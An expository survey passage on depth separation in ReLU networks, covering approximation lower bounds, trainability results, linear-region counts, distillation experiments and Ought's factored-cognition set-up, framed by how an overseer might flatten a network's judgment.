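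In *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) removed the restriction to radial functions by considering average error. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over the cube [−1, 1]^d, a depth-2 network can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to any fixed accuracy, using a width polynomial in the dimension d. The exponent is on the order of 1/ε² for a root-mean-square error of ε, so an error of 0.1 gives an exponent on the order of 100.

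Their proof writes the function as a sum of waves. A function that changes slowly contains little of the fast waves, so dropping them changes it little. Each remaining wave varies in a single direction, so ReLU units that vary in that direction can approximate it. With probability 0.9, a large enough random collection of hidden units will work, and only the output weights need to be fitted to the target. In principle, an overseer could use one long list of random features for every slowly varying judgment and change only the weight on each feature.

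Part of the explanation is that the average error over a cube can be small even when the error at some points is large. In a hundred dimensions, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could differ by as much as 20 between opposite corners of this cube. But Poincaré's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that its root-mean-square distance from its own mean is at most 2/π, or about 0.64, so the mean alone is already a fairly good approximation. The theorem does not cover other distributions, or cases where the error has to be small at every point.

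### A gap with slope, accuracy and domain size held constant

Safran, Reichman and Valiant settled the 2019 question in 2024 by choosing a different distribution. Their function contains inner product mod 2, the Boolean function that Hajnal and his coauthors had used to prove a lower bound for depth-2 threshold circuits. The full function takes a point with 4d coordinates, and the distribution always places that point in one of 2²ᵈ tiny cubes inside the unit ball, one for each pair of d-bit strings.

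Half of the coordinates encode the two strings. A 0 becomes a number just above 0, and a 1 becomes a number just above 1/(4√d), small enough for everything to fit in the ball. On its own, this encoding would make the function steep, because changing one bit moves the input only about 1/(4√d) but can change the output from 0 to 1. The other 2d coordinates therefore hold a label for each pair of strings, with any two labels at least 0.4 apart. The function ignores the labels, but they keep the cubes far enough apart for its slope to stay bounded by a constant.

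A depth-3 ReLU network of width 2d computes this function exactly on all the cubes. After rescaling, a 0 lies between 0 and ¼ and a 1 lies between ¾ and 1, so

[4x + 4y − 5]₊ − [4x + 4y − 6]₊

is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The second hidden layer then finds the parity of these results by counting, as the small network for three-bit parity did. At depth 2, a network with weights of at most C has an expected squared error above 1/400 unless its width is at least exp(Ω(d)) divided by a polynomial in C. For comparison, always answering ½ gives a squared error of ¼, and the same proof works for any constant below 1/16.

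The threshold-circuit theorem applies only to circuits that are right on every input, so the proof has to turn a network that is good on average into one that is always right. Inner product makes this possible. For any bit strings x′ and y′, with all sums taken mod 2,

⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨x + x′, y + y′⟩ + ⟨x′, y′⟩ + ⟨x + x′, y′⟩ + ⟨x′, y + y′⟩.

If x′ and y′ are random, this replaces a particular pair of strings with a longer pair that looks random but gives the same answer. Adding random padding and shuffling the positions disguises the original pair further. A network that is accurate on average is accurate on most of these disguised pairs, so averaging its outputs over many of them and rounding the result gives the right answer for every original pair. Flipping and reordering bits only changes the weights of the hidden units, so the combined network still has depth 2. Replacing its units with threshold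 gates would give a small depth-2 threshold circuit for inner product, which cannot exist if the weights are small.

So an overseer gains nothing here by accepting a scorecard that is only good on average, since she could convert it into one that never fails. But the inputs are highly artificial, because each lies close to one of exponentially many isolated points. The theorem by Hsu and colleagues implies that the input distribution must be far from uniform in some way.

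*Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, October 2026) uses a common distribution and lets the function oscillate instead. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the function is sin(4π√d‖x‖²), for even d. A depth-3 network can approximate it with polynomial width. For any sufficiently small fixed error, a depth-2 network whose weights obey the same bound needs width 2^(d/4), up to polynomial factors. The proof averages each hidden unit over all rotations, which leaves almost no overlap with the fast-changing part of a radial function. The proof checker Lean has verified every theorem in the paper.

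At a typical input, the slope of this function can reach 8πd, or about 2,500 for d = 100. A less steep function probably would not have worked, since Hsu and colleagues also sketch a version of their approximation theorem for Gaussian inputs.

### Why larger fixed depths resisted proof

All of these results concern depths 3 and 2. In 2020, Vardi and Shamir offered an explanation for why nobody had managed to separate larger fixed depths. They considered functions and inputs that meet three regularity conditions:

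- Nearly all inputs lie within a distance of the origin that is polynomial in d.
- With the other coordinates fixed, no coordinate is likely to fall in a very short interval.
- The function's values are at most polynomially large, apart from a negligible part.

Suppose that, under these conditions, some function has a polynomial-width approximation at a fixed ReLU depth k′ but not at depth k, where k is at least 4. Then some Boolean function has polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 3k′ + 1 but none of depth k − 2.

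| ReLU depth k that is too shallow | Consequence for threshold circuits |
|---|---|
| 3 | none known |
| 4 | some larger fixed depth is more powerful than depth 2, even with arbitrary weights |
| 5 | some larger fixed depth is more powerful than depth 3 |
| 6 or more | some larger fixed depth is more powerful than depth k − 2, in the range where the natural proofs barrier applies |

Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove the statements in the last three rows. The proof that connects them to neural networks replaces most of a ReLU network with a threshold circuit. It first rounds each coordinate of the input to one of polynomially many values. These values have short binary codes, so threshold gates can carry out the network's additions and multiplications on bits, in depth 3k′ + 1. A final step turns the bits back into a number. If a threshold circuit of depth k − 2 could compute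 the same bits, replacing the deeper circuit with it would give a ReLU network of depth k that approximates the function. The proof assumes that no such network exists, so no threshold circuit of depth k − 2 can compute those bits.

Rounding is the difficult step, because a network with huge weights might give very different outputs for an input and its rounded version. But if only one coordinate varies, the network's output consists of polynomially many straight pieces. Clipping keeps the output within a bounded range, so a very steep piece must be very short. The condition on short intervals then makes a random input unlikely to land near a very steep piece.

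The same construction gives a general way to remove large weights. If a function meets the conditions and a polynomial-width network of fixed depth k approximates it, then a polynomial-width network of depth 3k + 3 with at most polynomially large weights also approximates it. Removing large weights from threshold circuits takes only one extra layer.

Vardi and Shamir's barrier does not apply to separating depth 4 from depth 3, but they also showed that the familiar hard functions could not separate these depths, so a different kind of function was needed. If a radial function of radially distributed inputs meets the conditions, no fixed depth beyond 3 helps, because only a function of one variable remains once the network has computed the distance. The same is true of functions that depend on a single coordinate, like the tent map.

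### An exponential saving from every added layer

In August 2026, Safran proved that one more layer can save exponentially many units at every depth. For every k ≥ 2 and d ≥ 2, he constructed a function of d inputs, with values between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and a probability distribution over its inputs. A network of depth k + 1 and width at most Cd⁴ computes the function exactly, where C is a constant that does not depend on d or k. Any network of depth k has an expected squared error of at least 1/24, unless its width exceeds

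2ᵈ / (2d(k − 1)).

The theorem puts no limit on the weights of the shallower network. It is the first exponential separation between any two fixed depths of ReLU networks where the shallower one has depth 3 or more.

For d = 40 and k = 3, the bound is 2⁴⁰/160, or about 6.9 billion units. Safran leaves C unspecified, but the constants in his proof give a depth-4 network with about 29 million units in each of its first two hidden layers and three in the last. The advantage appears only when d is above 30:

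| Inputs d | Width of the depth-4 construction | Width a depth-3 network must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 million | 13,107 |
| 30 | 9.3 million | 8.9 million |
| 40 | 29 million | 6.9 billion |
| 60 | 146 million | 4.8 quadrillion |

An error of 1/24 is large for this function, since always answering ½ gives a squared error of 1/12. For d = 40, a depth-3 network with up to 6.9 billion units per layer can at most halve that error. With a million units per layer, it can reduce the error by less than 0.01 percent.

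### Copying a function 2ᵈ times

The construction starts with a function that has the shape of a ridged roof,

h₀(x) = [1 − |x₁|]₊,

on the cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. A network with no hidden layers can output only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The best such approximation to the roof is the constant ½, with a squared error of 1/12.

Each further layer of depth replaces the function with 2ᵈ shrunken copies of itself, placed in tiny cubes near the corners of a larger cube. In d dimensions, one layer with about d⁴ units can fold all 2ᵈ tiny cubes onto a single one. For an input in one of these cubes, the layer identifies the nearest corner from the signs of the coordinates, subtracts the corner's position, and magnifies the result. The network for the previous function then processes this magnified input. Telgarsky's tent map also makes copies by folding,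 but on a line a hidden layer of w units can make only about w copies.

A person could follow a transcript of this computation. Each round consists of finding the corner, subtracting it and magnifying the result. For k = 3, there are two rounds, and then the person reads off the height of the roof.

Most of the d⁴ units are there to handle small shifts in the corners' positions. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a plane in three dimensions. In a perfect cube, one hyperplane can pass through half of the corners, so a single unit could affect half of the copies. Safran moves the corners slightly so that no hyperplane touches more than d of the tiny cubes. No arrangement could lower that limit, since any d points lie on a common hyperplane.

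The shifts must be irregular but computable by a small layer, so Safran builds them from parities. For each of about 5.5d³ random sets of coordinates, the layer determines whether the number of negative signs is odd or even, using 2d ReLU units per set. Weighted sums of the results then give the shift for each corner.

### Merging a narrow layer away

The proof of the lower bound starts with a network of depth k and width w. Each unit in its first hidden layer switches between off and on along a hyperplane, so together the units switch inside at most wd of the 2ᵈ tiny cubes. Throughout any other cube, each unit is either always off and outputs zero, or always on and outputs its weighted sum. The next layer's weights can therefore absorb the first layer on that cube, leaving a network of depth k − 1 and width at most w that has to approximate an exact copy of the previous function.

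The same argument then removes the next layer, and after k − 1 rounds there are no hidden layers left. On every copy that survives all the rounds the squared error is at least 1/12, so the overall error is at least

(1/12) · (1 − wd/2ᵈ)^(k−1).

With d = 40, k = 3 and w = 6.9 billion, the units switch inside at most a quarter of the cubes in each round. At least 9/16 of the copies therefore remain after both rounds, and 9/16 of 1/12 is a little more than 1/24.

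The switching lemma also removes layers one at a time, but only after fixing inputs at random. Here the target has so many copies that a narrow layer must be idle on most of them, so no inputs need to be fixed.

### The price in scale

The cubes have to be extremely small, because otherwise a hyperplane passing close to a few of them could touch too many. Each round shrinks the copies by a factor of at least 2 to the power of d³. For d = 40 and k = 3, the two rounds together shrink them by a factor of at least 2¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 38,000 digits.

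Safran stretches the whole construction to bring the slope down to 1, which puts every input exponentially far from the origin. Without the stretching, the inputs stay inside an ordinary cube but the slope is exponentially large. Rescaling can shift this factor between the slope and the distance from the origin, but cannot remove it. Telgarsky's tent map also has an exponential slope, 2ᵏ after k folds, but it is far smaller. An overseer following the transcript for d = 40 would have to know each coordinate to tens of thousands of digits.

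This scale also lets the theorem avoid the barrier that Vardi and Shamir found. Their reduction needs nearly all inputs to lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, but in Safran's distribution none do once d is large. Rounding each coordinate to one of polynomially many values would merge vast numbers of copies. The construction satisfies the other two regularity conditions, so if anyone reduced the scale to a polynomial while keeping the rest of the theorem, the cases with k ≥ 4 would settle the old questions about threshold circuits. The case of depth 4 against depth 3 would have no such consequence, and Safran suggests it as the natural next step.

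For k = 2, the theorem answers another question from the 2019 paper. Earlier separations of depth 3 from depth 2 allowed unlimited weights or kept the inputs within a bounded region, but not both. The new theorem does both, although the region is exponentially large. Cutting off the distant inputs in Eldan and Shamir's distribution would not have been enough, because a network with unlimited weights might make nearly all of its error on those inputs.

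For a judgment on an ordinary scale, theorems show that going from depth 3 to depth 2 can make an approximate version exponentially larger. No theorem yet shows the same for going from depth 4 to depth 3, or from any greater fixed depth to the one below it.

### Exact representation

The exponential scale is unnecessary if the shallower network must match the target exactly. Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-linear function, whose graph consists of flat pieces that join without jumps. Researchers have separately studied how many layers are needed to represent every such function exactly when the width is unlimited.

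The standard test case is the maximum of several numbers. A network can compute it by comparing the numbers in pairs, then comparing the winners, as in a knockout tournament, so its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. One hidden layer is too few even for the maximum of 0, x and y. The graph of that function has three creases, each running from the origin in one direction. A ReLU unit in the first layer creates a crease along a whole straight line, and no sum of such units can produce creases that all end at a point.

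In 2021, Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers are too few to compute the maximum of five numbers. Egor Bakaev and colleagues disproved this with an explicit construction, as Safran recounts. In July 2026, Kilian Rueß and colleagues showed that two hidden layers are enough for the maximum of up to ten numbers, and for every continuous piecewise-linear function of up to nine inputs. The title of *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (October 2026) suggests that two are enough in general.

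A function that can be represented at depth 3 may still need a very large network at that depth. In the same paper as the hierarchy, Safran constructed a function on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ with values from 0 to 1 and slope at most 2√d. A depth-4 network with hidden layers of width Cd⁴, 2d and 1 computes it. Any depth-3 network that matches it everywhere inside the cube needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹/d units in its first hidden layer, or about 13.7 billion for d = 40.

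The function is a slightly distorted version of the pyramid [1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|]₊. At 2ᵈ⁻¹ points along the pyramid's edge, a suitable two-dimensional slice has the same kind of creases as the maximum of 0, x and y, so no depth-2 network can match the function near any of these points. If a depth-3 network matches it near one of them, some first-layer unit must switch exactly at that point. Otherwise, the first layer would merge into the next one there, leaving a depth-2 network. The distortion moves the points so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, and each unit can therefore switch at no more than d points.

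This argument depends on what happens at individual points. The theorem does not rule out a small depth-3 network that rounds off the creases by an amount too small to notice, and such a network could still be useful to an overseer.

The trade-off that Krishnan and Mossel proved for their square-root function also requires exact outputs. Ignoring the constant, the lower bound on width for n = 60 falls from about a million at depth 3 to about a thousand at depth 6 and four at depth 30. Polynomial width is impossible if the depth grows more slowly than n/log n. But the efficient network has depth n + 1, so the theorem does not separate two fixed depths. For a network one layer shallower, it gives only a constant lower bound on width.

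All these functions were designed to be hard, so they may not be typical. Safran summarizes a 2026 result by Moritz Grillo and Guido Montúfar about networks that were not designed this way. For a whole region of possible weight settings, a ReLU network computes a function that no shallower network with generic weights can represent exactly, whatever its width. Generic weights are weights that satisfy no special equations. A shallower network with specially chosen weights may still represent the function, and the result gives no lower bound on how large that network would have to be.

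## Flattening networks that have been trained, 2014 to 2026

A function can be hard to flatten even if no training procedure ever produces it, as is probably true of Telgarsky's folded interval. Someone overseeing a particular trained network needs to know which hard-to-flatten functions training can produce, and how hard it has been to flatten networks that people have trained.

### Functions that gradient descent misses

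Gradient descent, the basic training method for neural networks, repeatedly changes every weight a little to reduce the error. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent fails on any function that depth-3 networks cannot predict noticeably better than a constant guess, even if the network being trained is deep enough to compute the function exactly.

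In their setting, the correct answers are 1 and −1, and the loss is scaled so that a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. A network weakly approximates the target if its loss is at most 1 minus the reciprocal of some polynomial. If no depth-3 ReLU network weakly approximates the target, even with somewhat more than polynomial width, then gradient descent on a network with polynomially many weights, starting from standard random values, leaves the loss almost unchanged after any polynomial number of steps.

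The main example is a yes-or-no version of Telgarsky's function, which cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal stripes and labels them 1 and −1 in turn. A network of depth n can compute it. A network of depth at most √n and width w has a loss of at least

1 − (4w)^√n / 2ⁿ.

For n = 100, every network of depth 10 and width 64 therefore has a loss within a millionth of 1.

Training stalls because the gradient of a freshly initialized network is close to zero. Apart from its sign, the gradient for one weight is the average, over all inputs x, of the correct answer times the output's response to a small change in that weight. This response does not vary very fast with x, so on two neighbouring stripes it is nearly the same while the correct answers are opposite, and the contributions nearly cancel. If the response has slope at most L, the average is at most L/2ⁿ⁺¹, which for n = 20 is about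 half a millionth of L. Malach and colleagues point out that rescaling the gradient to a fixed length does not help in practice, because for larger n a computer with finite precision cannot distinguish the gradient from zero.

The theorem also implies a kind of flattening, because whenever gradient descent makes real progress in this setting, some depth-3 network predicts the target slightly better than chance. That network would be of little use to an overseer. Its advantage over guessing may be tiny, and the width in the theorem grows exponentially with the number of inputs, a number the proof treats as fixed. The proof also assumes exact gradients and smooth activation functions, so it does not strictly apply to the training of ReLU networks.

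Shallow networks can also be hard to train. One hidden layer of at most 100 ReLU units can compute the parity of any chosen subset of 100 bits, but a learning algorithm that isn't given the subset has 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to choose from. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so a statistic that helps confirm one candidate is useless for nearly all the others. Malach and colleagues use this to show that no efficient statistical-query algorithm, meaning one that works from approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples, can learn parities. They prove the same for inner product mod 2 on an unknown subset of positions, a function that also separates depth 3 from depth 2.

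Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that gradient descent on one example at a time can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm if the network is suitably designed. For example, it can find the hidden subset by solving a system of equations. A general proof that this form of training fails would have to rest on unproven assumptions like those behind cryptography.

The theorem also does not cover the best-known separations of depth 3 from depth 2, by Eldan and Shamir, Daniely, and Safran and Shamir. Depth-2 networks seem able to predict those functions somewhat better than chance, so the theorem's condition for failure does not hold.

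### A ball that training does find

Safran and Shamir's indicator of a ball is one of those functions. They had trained networks to compute it but had not proved that training would work. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, proved that it does for a slightly different network. This network has one hidden layer of sigmoidal units with fixed random weights, so gradient descent adjusts only the output weights. The final step clips the weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1.

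Clipping makes the task much easier because the weighted sum only has to be at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside, instead of exactly 1 and exactly 0. Enough random units can achieve this for nearly all points. For radially symmetric data that meet some mild conditions, the number of units, examples and training steps needed is polynomial in the number of inputs d and in 1/ε, where ε is the squared error.

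The theorem's polynomials require at least 12,000⁴ hidden units, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, and a sample that grows with the cube of that number, which comes to more than 10⁵² examples. Safran and Lee did not try to reduce the constants, and the earlier experiment succeeded with 120 hidden units and 500,000 examples.

They proved two lower bounds for depth-2 networks without the clipping. Under a distribution with many very distant inputs, no algorithm that returns such a network in less than exponential time gets the squared error below a constant times 1/d⁴. Under a distribution confined to a bounded region, standard gradient descent needs time exponential in the smaller of d and 1/√ε, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For fixed ε, the second bound is only polynomial in d, with an exponent proportional to 1/√ε. That bound could not be much stronger, because depth-2 networks of polynomial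 width can approximate a ball to any fixed accuracy on a bounded region.

Training can learn this function to high accuracy with the extra step but not without it. The difference is small for an overseer, because the network that succeeds is only a scorecard with a soft cutoff.

### Learning with small weights

Counting units may be the wrong way to compare depths when networks have more weights than training examples. Many training procedures favour small weights rather than few units, for instance by adding a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) therefore allowed unlimited width and asked how many examples a learner needs if it balances training error against this sum.

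Their target replaces the sine in Daniely's function with a sawtooth of 3d cycles, applied to √d⟨x, x′⟩ for unit vectors x and x′ in d dimensions. A depth-3 learner needs on the order of d¹⁵/ε² examples to reach a squared error of ε. A depth-2 learner with fewer than 2^(Cd) examples, for some constant C, has an expected squared error of at least 0.0001, even if someone who knows the target picks the best balance between error and weight size.

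The depth-2 learner fails because memorizing the examples takes smaller weights than approximating the target function. A depth-2 network close to the target needs exponentially large weights, but a depth-2 network can fit m examples exactly with a sum of squared weights that grows only slightly faster than m. A learner that favors small weights will therefore not select the accurate network until m is itself exponential.

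This matters for anyone who plans to flatten a deep network by training a shallow one on its answers. The deep network can label any number of new inputs, but labeling exponentially many is infeasible. The error of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical deviation of only 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the theorem does not rule out a less accurate shallow version. Parkinson and colleagues also proved that there is no comparable gap in the other direction, since a depth-3 learner needs only polynomially many examples whenever a depth-2 learner of this kind does. They consider which network the learner selects, and leave open whether gradient descent would reach it.

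### Building large parities out of small ones

All of these results on successful learning compare networks with one or two layers of nonlinear units. In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee published *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, which proved the first separation in which an efficient learner whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs outperforms networks of any fixed depth.

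Their functions take bits written as 1 and −1, so that the product of several bits is their parity. For eight bits, one of the functions is

f = [½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈] / √3.

The pairs, the groups of four and the full product each contribute a third of the function's average square. The other functions in the family have the same form but pair the terms in a different order at each level, and the learner does not know the order.

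Methods that work from averages cannot feasibly learn a single parity on an unknown set of bits, but here the learner can use the small parities to find the large ones. It first estimates the average of f times the product of each pair of bits (x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and so on) and finds the four pairs whose average is not close to zero. In the next layer it multiplies those pairs with each other and tests the results in the same way to find the groups of four. With 1,024 bits, an eleven-layer network tests about 2.1 million candidate products per layer, out of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible parities. Ren and colleagues call functions with this property hierarchical staircase functions. They prove that the number of examples and the running time needed to learn them are polynomial in the number of bits, the number of terms and the inverse of the smallest coefficient.

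An overseer could read the result as a step-by-step record of the computation. Each step multiplies the outputs of two earlier steps, and she can test it against data before reading the next.

Any network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width has a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4 on these functions once the number of bits, d, is large enough. Always answering 0 gives an error of 1. The proof of this lower bound replaces each activation function with a polynomial and shows that the network is close to a polynomial of degree well below √d. But at least a third of the target's average square lies in products of √d or more bits, which no polynomial of lower degree can reproduce.

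This argument needs strong assumptions. The activation functions must be smooth, which allows sigmoid units but not ReLUs. Each layer's weight matrix may stretch a vector by a factor of at most d^c, where d is the number of inputs and c shrinks rapidly with depth. For two hidden layers, c must be below 1/4,096, so with a million inputs the factor must stay below about 1.003. Any fixed factor is allowed once there are enough inputs, but a factor of 2 requires more than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ of them.

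Without these assumptions, the functions are easy to flatten. Computing parity by counting takes one ReLU unit per bit. Each of the d bits appears in one product per level, so d units are enough for each of the log₂ d levels. For 1,024 bits, a single hidden layer of 10,240 units computes the function exactly. The layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of more than 500, so the network falls outside the theorem. As with parity itself, an overseer who accepts a count as a single step avoids the exponential growth in size.

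The learning procedure also differs from ordinary training. The network forms every product of up to a fixed number of earlier results. The algorithm trains one layer at a time, one weight at a time, using fresh data for each layer and setting small weights to zero. Ren and colleagues show that the finished network can be rewritten as a conventional one that meets every condition of the lower bound except the one on depth. They name ordinary end-to-end training as the next problem.

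### An exact list, one rule per region

Whatever function training arrives at, a ReLU network can always be flattened exactly. Once we know which units are on, the output is a linear function of the input. The set of inputs that switch on the same units is called an activation region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that every such region is convex, and linear inequalities, at most one per unit, describe it. The network is therefore equivalent to a list of rules, each of which gives some inequalities and a formula to use where they hold. For Telgarsky's tent map applied twice, the list has four rules:

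- if x is at most ¼, the output is 4x
- if x is between ¼ and ½, the output is 2 − 4x
- if x is between ½ and ¾, the output is 4x − 2
- if x is above ¾, the output is 4 − 4x.

The length of the list depends on how many regions there are. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound on the largest possible number. With n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, none smaller than n₀, some choice of weights gives at least

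⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

regions on which the function is linear. Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n.

A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of eight units each can divide the plane into 9,472 regions. In the first layer, four units fold the plane along one axis and four along the other, which stacks a 4 × 4 grid of cells onto a single cell. The second layer folds that cell the same way, so the stack now contains 256 cells of the original plane. The eight units of the third layer draw eight lines across the stack, cutting it into 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 pieces, and each piece appears once in every cell, for a total of 256 × 37 = 9,472 regions. A single hidden layer of 24 units can draw only 24 lines across the plane, which gives at most 1 + 24 + 276 = 301 regions.

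Montúfar and colleagues note that small changes to the weights do not destroy these regions, so random weights have some chance of producing as many, though it may be very small. Hanin and Rolnick measured what happens in practice. They proved that, for random starting weights under reasonable conditions, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T × number of units)^n₀ / n₀!

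when there are at least as many units as inputs. T is a constant that depends on how steep the units' responses are and how their constants are distributed, and the number of layers does not otherwise appear.

Hanin and Rolnick expected a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units to have about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and found about that many before training. The formula of Montúfar and colleagues shows that the maximum for such a network is at least 34,668,544. Hanin and Rolnick then trained the network for 2,000 passes through the data to memorize random points with random yes-or-no labels, a task on which extra regions should help. Over 40 runs, the number of regions rose somewhat, and more when there was more to memorize, but it never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value. When there were too many points, training failed. Networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of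 handwritten digits, behaved similarly on two-dimensional slices through the space of images.

Many regions can appear only if a typical unit switches on and off many times as the input changes. That requires either very steep responses or a precise match between the weights of different layers, as in the folding construction, and gradient descent seems to produce neither. The evidence for this last claim comes from experiments with small, fully connected networks, because the theorem guarantees nothing about the end of training.

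A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 96 units has at most 4,657 regions. By this measure, the trained deep networks were about as complicated as shallow networks of the same size. The two kinds of network still differ, because each unit in a single hidden layer switches along a complete straight line, while the boundaries in a deep network can bend.

Even with one hidden layer, a trained network can have too many regions to list if it has enough inputs. With ten inputs instead of two, a single hidden layer of 96 units can have nearly 13 trillion regions. An overseer who wanted the exact list for a network that reads ten numbers from a loan file could face this problem.

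### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

If an approximation is good enough, one can train a shallow network to copy the deep one. This is usually called distillation, with the deep network as teacher and the shallow one as student. The student trains on the teacher's numerical scores for every possible answer instead of the correct labels, so it also learns, for example, when the teacher scores "cat" only slightly above "dog".

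In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) tried this on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech where the task is to identify the individual sounds. Their teacher was an ensemble that averaged the scores of nine convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions of the input, so many units share the same few weights.

| Network | Parameters | Trained on | Error rate |
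|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | labels | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | teacher's scores | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | labels | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | teacher's scores | 20.0% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 units | 12 million | labels | 21.9% |
| Convolutional layer and three hidden layers | 13 million | labels | 19.5% |
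| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks | 125 million | labels | 18.5% |

The student with 8,000 units did slightly better than a network with three hidden layers and the same number of parameters. When trained on the original labels, the same shallow design had done clearly worse. So at least part of the advantage of depth on this task came from easier training, and Ba and Caruana saw little evidence that shallow networks lacked the capacity for it.

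Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, were less clear. They gave the student one convolutional layer because fully connected students did badly. This student reached 85.8 percent accuracy with about 70 million parameters, while its teacher, an ensemble of four networks, reached 89 percent.

Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a stronger teacher and tighter limits on size. The teacher was an ensemble of sixteen networks, each with eight convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and reached 93.8 percent accuracy. The students trained on 160 passes of randomly altered training images labelled with the teacher's scores. An automatic search chose the layer widths and training settings for every type of student,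 to reduce the chance that a student failed only because of poor tuning.

| Student | Accuracy with 1 million parameters | Accuracy with 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fully connected hidden layer | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| 2 fully connected hidden layers | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| 5 fully connected hidden layers | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
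| 3 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

(The convolutional students also have one fully connected hidden layer.)

Urban and colleagues concluded that networks need to be both deep and convolutional on this task. The smallest student with two convolutional layers was slightly more accurate than the largest with one, with about a thirtieth of the parameters. But moderate flattening reduced accuracy only slightly. The best student had half as many layers as the networks in the ensemble, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the best individual network's 92.8 percent.

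The largest gap in the table comes from convolution rather than depth. A single convolutional layer gained more than fifteen points, while going from one to five fully connected layers gained little over one. A convolutional layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer with the same weights repeated at every position, so replacing it doesn't change the network's depth. But 200 filters on an image of 32 by 32 pixels become about 200,000 separate units, which exceeds the parameter limit. The shared version is also far easier for an overseer to check, since she can examine one filter and rely on it at every position.

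Failure in these experiments is weaker evidence than success. A shallow student that matches its teacher proves that a shallow network of that size can be that accurate, but when a student falls short, training may have failed to find better weights. No theorem rules out an accurate student with one hidden layer and 31.6 million parameters. Both studies also date from a time when recognizing ten kinds of object in tiny photographs was still a demanding benchmark.

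### Equal scores and equal functions

The TIMIT student with 400,000 units had nearly the same error rate as a single convolutional network. This shows that a network with one hidden layer can be about as accurate as that convolutional network, but not that it can compute the same function. Two networks can be right equally often and still make different mistakes, and these two had no particular reason to make the same ones, because the student had learned from an ensemble of nine networks.

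The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. Urban and colleagues' teacher network got about 620 of them wrong and their best student got about 740 wrong, so the two disagreed on at least 120 images, and on 1,360 if they never erred on the same image. The largest student with one convolutional layer got 1,230 wrong, so it disagreed with the teacher on between 610 and 1,850 images. Training on the teacher's scores makes the low end of these ranges more plausible, but only a direct comparison of the answers would show how often the networks disagreed.

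Even perfect agreement on the test set would guarantee agreement only on average, not on unusual inputs. The exact list of linear rules covers those inputs too, but it is far too long.

How much disagreement between the teacher and the student matters depends on which network is used to make decisions. If the teacher is used and the student only serves to explain it, then whenever the two disagree, the overseer has checked reasons that the teacher did not use. If the student replaces the teacher, the overseer no longer needs the two to agree, but the student makes more mistakes. On the CIFAR-10 test, the student with four convolutional layers would make about 120 more errors than the teacher, and the student with a single fully connected hidden layer would make about 2,360 more.

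## Rewriting a judgment as a list, a tree or a transcript, 2018 to 2026

Distillation and the exact list of linear regions both start from a finished network and produce a flatter one. In 2018 the non-profit Ought approached the same problem with people instead of networks, asking how much thinking can be split into small pieces that different people do separately.

### Factored cognition

Ought (2018) named this question factored cognition. In its set-up, a person receives a question in a workspace and has perhaps 15 minutes. She can write notes, reply, or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. Each person sees only their own question and the answers to the sub-questions they ask. Because no one works long enough to build up an unwritten understanding, the reasoning behind the final answer has to appear in writing.

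Messages can also contain pointers, which are references to larger objects, so someone can ask why a character in a novel crashed the car without pasting in the novel. With pointers, the workspaces can run any algorithm, because people can act out a programming-language interpreter one instruction at a time. Ought concluded that any failure of such a system to solve a problem happens because the people in it, working in short stretches, did not come up with the right program, not because the system could not run it.

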